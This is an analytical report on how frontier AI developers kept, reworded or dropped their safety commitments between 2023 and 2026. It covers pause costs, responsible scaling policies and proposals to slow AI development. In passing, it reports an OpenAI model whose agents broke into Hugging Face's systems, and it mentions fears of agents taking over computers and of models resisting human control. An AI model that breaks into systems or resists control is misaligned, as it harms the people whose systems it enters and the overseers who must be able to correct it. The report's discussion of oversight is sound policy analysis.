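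There is little sign that it did. In July, 43.5% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points in a month, while OpenAI's share rose only 0.23 points to 39.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. These figures count customers, though, so they would not show a firm halving its spending.

OpenAI also delayed a general release at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. It objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users and shouldn't become the default. It complied because it thought cooperation was "the strongest path to broader availability", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI scheduled the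 general release for July 9, thirteen days after the limited one.

The wait did OpenAI no visible harm. By late August its annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of July, or about $10 billion a year, and people familiar with the business told Hammond that GPT-5.6 had boosted it. Even if GPT-5.6 had produced the whole increase from its first day, a thirteen-day delay would have cost OpenAI about $370 million in revenue. GPT-5.6 was also much cheaper than Fable, which may explain some of its success.

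Neither episode shows what happens to a developer that pauses alone. Anthropic never had to compete with a generally available GPT-5.6 while Fable was off the market, and OpenAI competed with Fable for only about a week before its own release. If Anthropic had chosen to wait nineteen days while OpenAI sold a better model to everyone, it could have lost much more.

### The slow third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz counts a weak period for Claude models among several causes of the slowdown. If weaker models did cause it, the slowdown shows what a developer can lose by falling behind, even without a pause.

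The withdrawal of Fable can't explain much of the slowdown, because most of it came after July, and by then Fable was back on sale. July's annualized figure of $65 billion implies revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves about $11.5 billion for August and September, so revenue grew only about 4% a month after July. If the $65 billion described the rate at the end of July, the later growth was closer to 8%.

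Some of Anthropic's best customers were spending less on AI overall. Among the 1% of businesses that spend the most per employee, median spending fell by 9.7% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which mentions summer holidays as one benign explanation. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that this group's spending had peaked in July. The average price that businesses paid for a given amount of AI text had also dropped 41% since March. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

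Spending on OpenAI by businesses on Ramp was growing faster than their spending on Anthropic in the third quarter, which doesn't fit a general slump (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Kharazian, quoted by Hammond, attributed this to a very good model from OpenAI and a disappointing one from Anthropic. Yet the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose again in August, to 43.8%. Anthropic seems to have kept its customers but lost some of their additional spending to a rival with a better or cheaper product. The loss was probably real, but the published figures can't separate it from the effects of falling prices, the summer and the data-retention rule.

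### A month's delay beside a filter

Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters works out at about 13.6% a month. At that rate, a hypothetical company that takes in $6.0 billion this month would take in $6.8 billion, $7.7 billion and $8.8 billion over the next three. If something set all its growth back by a month, it would take in $6.0 billion, $6.8 billion and $7.7 billion instead. Each month's revenue would be 12% lower, and over the three months the company would lose $2.8 billion in revenue.

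A misuse filter that uses 1% of the computing that serves customers would have cost Anthropic up to about $15 million in the second quarter, or 0.13% of revenue, if the company had computing to spare. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. Gan calculates that at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, so serving them cost up to about $1.5 billion in the quarter. If the company was short of computing, the filter would have taken up capacity it could have sold, and the cost could have been as much as 1% of revenue.

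| | Revenue lost | Loss on a quarter's revenue of $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter, with computing to spare** | 0.13% | $22 million |
| **Filter, when computing is short** | 1% | $170 million |
| **Month's delay, growth of 35% a month (second quarter)** | 26% | $4.4 billion |
| **Month's delay, growth of 13.6% a month (third-quarter average)** | 12% | $2.0 billion |
| **Month's delay, growth of 4% a month (estimate for August and September)** | 4% | $0.7 billion |
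| **Month's delay, growth of 1.65% a month (all AI spending on Ramp, October)** | 1.6% | $0.3 billion |

At the third-quarter average growth rate, a month's delay costs between 12 and 90 times as much as the filter. At 1.65% growth a month, the delay costs less than twice as much as a filter that displaces sales. The filter also costs money for as long as the model is on sale, whereas the losses from a delay stop when growth stops. A promise to pause is therefore hardest to keep in a boom and might be affordable a year later.

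The delay figures are much too high for a developer that holds back a single model, because they assume that the whole business stops growing for a month. The developer would keep selling its other models, and customers would keep finding new uses for them. In July, the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Fable's 11% share of a month's revenue was about $600 million at the July rate. By that measure, a month without Fable would cost Anthropic at most that amount, and only once rather than every month until growth ended.

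As with closed accounts, the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. But none of these figures includes the customers and researchers who leave permanently.

### What the computing is for

How a developer uses its own computing also indicates how much it values a lead. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users, up from at least 62% in 2025. Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing had historically exceeded supply, which means it could have sold more but chose not to.

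According to the second-quarter figures, each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing for paying customers brought in at least $7.70. Extra capacity would have earned less per dollar, but the company was evidently giving up a lot of revenue for research. Gan concludes that Anthropic values computing for research above what the same computing would earn from customers, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. It may also expect better models to earn more later, whatever its rivals do.

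Gan considers where a regulator should find more computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers worsens their service now but delays no new model. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the end of that research, when its computing power would be freed for other uses. But it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

Gan starts from a lab that spends 5% of its computing on safety and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same assumption as in his model of racing labs. (Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety, based on rough labels from a single week.) Each alternative below costs customers the same amount, equal to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get while the lab is developing its most advanced AI:

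| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| **Customers give up computing** | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% | None |
| **Capability research gives up computing** | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% | 1.2 months |
| **Customers give up computing, mostly early on** | 50% | Over a third at first, then falling | The rest | 51% | None |

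Early safety work helps most because it protects against everything that comes after it. Cutting capability research is a good way to do this work early only if customers couldn't use the computing that the lab frees when it finishes. If they could, they would lose much more from a late finish and would do better to give up some computing now.

This changes when a lab already puts most of its computing into research, because each percentage point it gives up then causes less delay. Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source in either case when the research share is above 64%. Anthropic's share is 73%, but that figure includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be lower. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its computing spending into research in 2024 and only about half in 2025. The cheaper source could therefore differ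 between companies and from year to year.

The lab Gan describes has no rivals. A developer in a race has a reason to take computing power from its customers, the opposite of what Gan recommends, because doing so reduces its sales but doesn't slow its development. But it can't take much when half of its customers already pay a competitor.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Leads among frontier developers have been short. Anthropic passed OpenAI in paying American businesses only in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3% on Ramp's figures. By August, OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly again. Ramp judges that open models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

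Many customers don't need the best model. Fable was the most capable model on the market in July, but its share of spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11% two months after its release. According to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026), this is a sign that businesses no longer switch automatically to the newest model. Anthropic's smaller, cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending within about a month of its launch. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, told Hammond. Accel has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to play down the value of its best model.

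A developer can therefore miss a few weeks of sales of its best model without losing many customers, and has a fair chance of winning back those it loses. Rivals with nearly equal models don't always take much business. Only 6.4% of the AI-using businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer open models, despite their lower prices.

A long pause is much riskier than a short delay. If Alder is three months behind Larch, Larch can hold back a finished model for two weeks and still release it before Alder has anything as good. But if Larch stops training for six months, it will be three months behind when it resumes. It might then recover, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI did so by releasing a strong new model, which Larch couldn't do until long after its pause ended.

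## What developers kept, reworded and dropped, 2023 to 2026

Publishing a policy takes a few weeks of staff time, but pausing training for six months may let rivals overtake a developer. If developers mainly keep the promises that burden them least, we would expect them to have kept publishing since 2023 and to have rewritten their promises to pause. Companies rarely announce that they have broken a promise, so most of the evidence comes from outside scorecards and from comparing successive versions of the same policy.

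### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, the first seven and the nine that joined later. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

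The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Security is expensive, but these scores may not show that companies neglect expensive promises. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how they did it, and they have good reason to keep some details from thieves. A few of the eleven barely develop models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50% on weight security, about the same as the average for all companies on all the commitments.

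The need for secrecy doesn't justify disclosing nothing, though. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a long list of planned security measures, including fake model weights to lure intruders and a rule that more than one person must approve access to the real ones. Other companies could have published something similar at almost no cost. The 17% therefore reflects what companies disclosed more than what they spent.

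The top six places all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Their high scores may reflect the greater scrutiny they attract or the larger staff they have to write reports. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anyone's behavior, because a company got the same credit for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment six months after making it, partly to help answer that question.

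### Cheap provisions that are missing

Companies' own safety frameworks also leave out some inexpensive measures. A company that adopted the best of its peers' provisions on each point would score 54% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practice would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. At least half of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

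Cost alone can't explain this, since appointing a risk officer is far cheaper than securing a data centre. Some companies may not have got round to it because the frameworks were new, and others may have appointed one without mentioning it. A risk officer who can block a release could also become very expensive later. A company that wants to be able to abandon an expensive promise has a reason to avoid even a cheap provision that would make this harder.

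### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history of any framework, because the company publishes old versions and a log of changes. It released nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The measures came in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the next tier in place before its models needed it.

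After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own record and admitted some small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin. It also dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of computing to draw out a model's ability. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. The new version was stricter in other ways, adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and requiring written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

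In March 2025, Anthropic added another threshold for weapons development but dropped its promise to define the tests for each tier before reaching the tier below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for the third tier, ASL-3, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state.

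Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. It argued that a bioweapon was more likely to come from one of the many users trying to get around the filters than from one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is sensible, but the timing was convenient, because a standard that covers those employees is much harder to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have missed the older standard.

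The promise to pause remained in place through all of these changes. Anthropic also paid for the ASL-3 filters and security, and later said they had come at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company" (Anthropic, 2026).

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two lists, the first of which covers what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second contains its recommendations for all frontier developers, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, repeats that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

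Anthropic's own promises are close to its recommendations for developers in the case of a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It promises to keep its existing filters and security, which it expects to meet the industry standard. The promises and recommendations differ much more for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that argument has to cover theft of the weights. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically and improve its own attacks on its safeguards.

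Anthropic's own list therefore consists mostly of tasks, while the recommendations describe a level of safety to reach. The chemical industry's code had the same weakness, because a company could follow all its management practices and still pollute as much as before. Anthropic's tasks are harder and more specific than most of those practices, but Anthropic could complete them all and still release a dangerous model.

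Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals, at least some with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too.

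Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In April, the Trust gained the power to request a review at other times. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. METR's reviews of the August 2026 report, and the METR team working inside the company, suggest that Anthropic has so far gone beyond the required minimum.

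What remains of the pause is in an appendix about competitors, which covers three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
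- Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has strong protections. Anthropic will then match them, and will delay if it needs time to do so.
- One rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of the three covers a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic says it may soon cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it would still need clear evidence that OpenAI and Google weren't about to catch up. Such evidence is hard to imagine when leads last only a few months.

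### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said that testing was much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took too long, and its results were too ambiguous to settle the question. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Finally, the protections for more capable models, such as RAND's highest level of weight security, might be impossible for one company to build.

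The last of these reasons is weaker than it sounds, because the old policy already required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build a protection. A company can always stop, though it may lose a great deal. Ambiguous tests are a better reason for a rewrite, because it is hard to justify halting a company on evidence that might mean nothing. But Anthropic had handled ambiguous results before by adding protections as a precaution, which worked while the protections were affordable. Its main argument was that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe by leaving the least careful developers in front.

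Some critics called the new version a broken promise, because Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for admitting this openly instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release.

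By its own account, Anthropic never trained a model past a line at which it had promised to stop. It says the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. It had also always described the policy as a living document. Critics fairly object that people rely on a promise to pause because they expect the company to keep it even when pausing puts it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew the promise once it could foresee that disadvantage.

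### Changes since then

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and in May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

The July revision changed what counts as automating AI research. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect progress that is speeding up, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown would not cross it. For example, if progress would have slowed from 100 units a year to 40 because good ideas had become harder to find, and AI tools multiplied the 40 by two and a half, progress would be back at 100 and the threshold would not be crossed. That is a reasonable reading, but it also postpones the mandatory outside review and the promise to delay when in the lead, since both depend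 on the same threshold. The revision also reduces who must see the complete Risk Reports inside the company, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had launched the security research projects by April, and in October it finished a system for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters, nearly three months early. The company had said it was only moderately confident of reaching that goal. But none of these goals required Anthropic to hold back a product.

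Then, on November 30, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no promise required it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and may be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved.

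Some headlines treated this and a separate decision as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse filters improved. It had limited its employees' use of one model too. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

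Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors didn't panic, but the rise is poor evidence that they like pauses, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and rumors of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it replaced this limit with a rule allowing it to release a "high" risk model once it had sufficiently reduced the danger. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 ratings already took safeguards into account. A model with dangerous abilities could have been rated "medium" if its filters were good enough.

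The Decoder reports that the 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk doesn't increase. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI might release even a "critical" model if a rival had already done so.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's risks, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the old "critical" level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Limiting persuasion could also have made models worse at writing and conversation, because these abilities are hard to separate.

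In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a model called Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Under the framework, the company then had to keep its most expensive promise, which was to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. It did so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time the company had put a model at that level.

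Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models during training, which uses about 20% more computing. If computing limits the work, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks. For comparison, Anthropic's filter for users adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model.

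OpenAI kept this promise in unusual circumstances. One of its unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company admitted that it had underestimated the model and so hadn't been monitoring it. Ignoring its framework a few weeks later would have been very embarrassing and might have provoked the government. Waiting was also easier than usual because GPT-5.6 was selling well.

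In the same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. The September rating of Astra still used the old version. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded in July the team responsible for the framework, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether what happened in August 2026 becomes a habit depends a lot on what the new version requires.

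### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind revised its 2024 framework twice in 2025. In February it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it added manipulation to the dangers it tests for and expanded its plans for models that might resist human control.

Meta's 2025 framework also depended on what rivals did, though less openly. A model counted as a "critical" risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released something just as dangerous, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new.

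Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The final version set the unusually clear target of a model answering fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions in a test. Outsiders can check this figure much more easily than a promise to manage risk appropriately, although a company can choose an easy test.

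### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's clause about competitors lets it relax an existing requirement if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second situation adds a requirement only if every relevant rival is careful. In a crowded field, one careless rival could be enough for OpenAI to relax its requirement and for Anthropic's not to apply.

Suppose Larch has four rivals, and each has an 80% chance of protecting its dangerous models properly. All four will do so 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, a clause like OpenAI's would let Larch relax its safeguards, and one like Anthropic's would not require it to match anyone. Adding rivals weakens either promise, even if each rival is fairly responsible.

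The company that benefits from the clause also decides whether it applies. Larch may honestly misjudge Alder's safeguards, which Alder keeps partly secret. If Larch then relaxes its own, Alder may see that as a reason to relax too. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase gives some protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

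These clauses have a precedent: a footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore less absolute than many people believed.

### Twenty percent for alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI far more capable than people. It set up a "superalignment" team led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

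OpenAI's pledge was much smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing in the first year and triples its supply every year, giving it 4,000 units over four years. OpenAI's wording could mean spending 20 units on alignment in total, which is 0.5% of that computing, or 20 units every year, which is 2%.

On these figures, OpenAI should have had enough computing to keep its promise, but doing so was hardest early on, when computing was scarcest and the team was competing with products for it. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it hadn't said how it would measure the 20% or when it would report. Other parts of the company may have done alignment work that the team's members didn't count. If the Fortune report is right, though, OpenAI failed to keep a promise that would have taken a shrinking share of its computing as it grew.

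### Commitments by cost and fate

The cost ratings in this table are rough judgments. "Low" means mainly staff time, "medium" means a noticeable but bearable amount of money, computing or effort, and "high" means delaying or giving up a product.

| Group | Commitment | Likely cost | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing** | Seoul signatories: publish a framework by early 2025 | Low | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
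| **Publishing** | xAI: finish its framework within three months | Low | Kept about three months late |
| **Publishing** | Anthropic: publish Risk Reports and changes to its policy | Low | Kept so far |
| **Evaluations** | Anthropic: test every three months | Medium | Missed by three days, then reworded |
| **Evaluations** | Anthropic: define tests for the next tier early | Medium | Dropped in 2025 |
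| **Misuse safeguards** | Anthropic: ASL-3 filters against weapons | Medium | Kept since May 2025 |
| **Misuse safeguards** | OpenAI: limits on persuasive models | Unclear | Dropped from the framework in 2025 |
| **Weight security** | White House signatories: protect model weights | Medium | Mostly undisclosed |
| **Weight security** | Anthropic: ASL-3 security | Medium | Kept after Anthropic narrowed it |
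| **Conditional pause** | Anthropic: no training or release without adequate safeguards | High | Dropped in 2026, apart from cases that depend on rivals |
| **Conditional pause** | OpenAI: no release above "medium" risk | High | Reworded in 2025 |
| **Conditional pause** | OpenAI: slow development of "critical" models | High | Kept in August 2026, with a rewrite under way |
| **Safety research** | OpenAI: 20% of 2023 computing for alignment | Medium | Reportedly not delivered |

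Cost explains some of this. Companies dropped or reworded two of the three expensive promises, and mostly kept the cheap publishing promises they had already started to fulfill. But thirteen commitments are too few for firm conclusions, and ten of them come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table also leaves out companies that never promised to pause, and so had no such promise to drop or reword.

### Where cost is a poor guide

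OpenAI's slowdown is the clearest case of a company keeping a promise to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company may also accept a disadvantage when it never made such a promise, or has since dropped it. Both companies could argue that they acted from conviction, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But both delays lasted only weeks, and each company set its own conditions for resuming. Neither delay shows what a company would do if a long pause let a rival take its customers.

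Developers neglected easy promises when nobody was waiting for the result. The eight Seoul signatories without a safety framework could have produced a simple one with a few people in a few weeks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, some weeks before publishing its safety report. Customers can buy a model without reading its safety report, so the people who write the reports have little power to delay a launch.

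Some revisions had more to do with what companies learned. Anthropic, for example, shifted from three-month to six-month testing, though it had missed the old deadline by only three days and had little to gain from avoiding it. It also found that quick biology tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, which would have been a problem for any policy built on thresholds, however much money the company had.

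If learning were the only cause, we would expect revisions to tighten promises about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic's revisions did both. Over three years it added reports, outside reviewers and powers for the Trust. It also added thresholds that could have stopped a release, but version 3.0 turned the strictest consequences of crossing them into recommendations. This pattern fits a company that was learning and also avoiding promises it might not be able to keep. The change to the insider standard in May 2025 could have had either motive, and outsiders could have told which only if Anthropic had published how well it met the old standard.

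## Why developers say they cannot slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Their leaders say no developer can slow down for long unless its rivals do too. These leaders know the business, so their statements are useful evidence of the pressure developers face. The statements are also self-interested, because a company that wants to keep racing would say it has no choice, and a company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down together and it stays ahead. It is therefore important to distinguish what each company promised to do itself from what it only asked of everyone.

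### Anthropic's case against a lone pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and Anthropic thought AI systems might eventually design their own successors, which it calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said a slowdown would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare. But it argued that if only the careful developers slowed down, the least careful ones would catch up, and everyone might be less safe. One company could pause immediately, Anthropic wrote, but this would mainly change who was leading.

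A useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The hardest part is that each would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Governments have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the methods and the trust.

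Anthropic promised to research such checks and organise discussions about them. It also wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. This is more a prediction than a promise, and it depends on a verification system that didn't exist. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objected that Anthropic was working on the easier problem. In the project's experience with cyberattacks, experts could work out what an international body should do, but couldn't get rival states to commit to it.

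The timing also made people suspicious. Quartz reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May and filed confidentially for a stock market listing the same week as the statement. Some sceptics saw the warning as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Telling investors that a product may soon improve itself is good advertising, but it is less clear that proposing a way to stop its development is too.

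### From a petition to the chief executives

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of competing developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

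The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz cites one count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said only that AI progress may someday become so fast that the world will need to slow it.

Six weeks later, some of them sounded more urgent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His warning is more credible than most because it includes his own employer, although OpenAI had released Astra only days earlier.

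In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for slower progress. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers.

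Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, but did not commit to any particular speed of development. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

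Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was notable because almost nobody from xAI had signed the July statement. But agreeing that everyone should slow down didn't commit any developer to doing so.

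Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, which leaked later that month, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors, so they tend to list every one they can think of. The warning protects Anthropic from lawsuits, but it doesn't commit the company to slowing down if the danger grows. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

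In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a less favorable view than Anthropic's June statement that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it would be pausing alone.

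| | What they bound themselves to | What they asked of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, June** | Research and discussions on how to verify a slowdown | A slowdown that each developer can check |
| **Employees, July** | Nothing | US support for international tools to slow AI |
| **Amodei, September** | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Common standards, limits on speed and talks with authoritarian governments |
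| **Amodei and Anthropic, November** | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and a trial 14-day wait before using new models in research | A law with testing, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits |

### The White House accord

The developers had a chance to agree on a common speed on September 29, when they met President Trump at the White House. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

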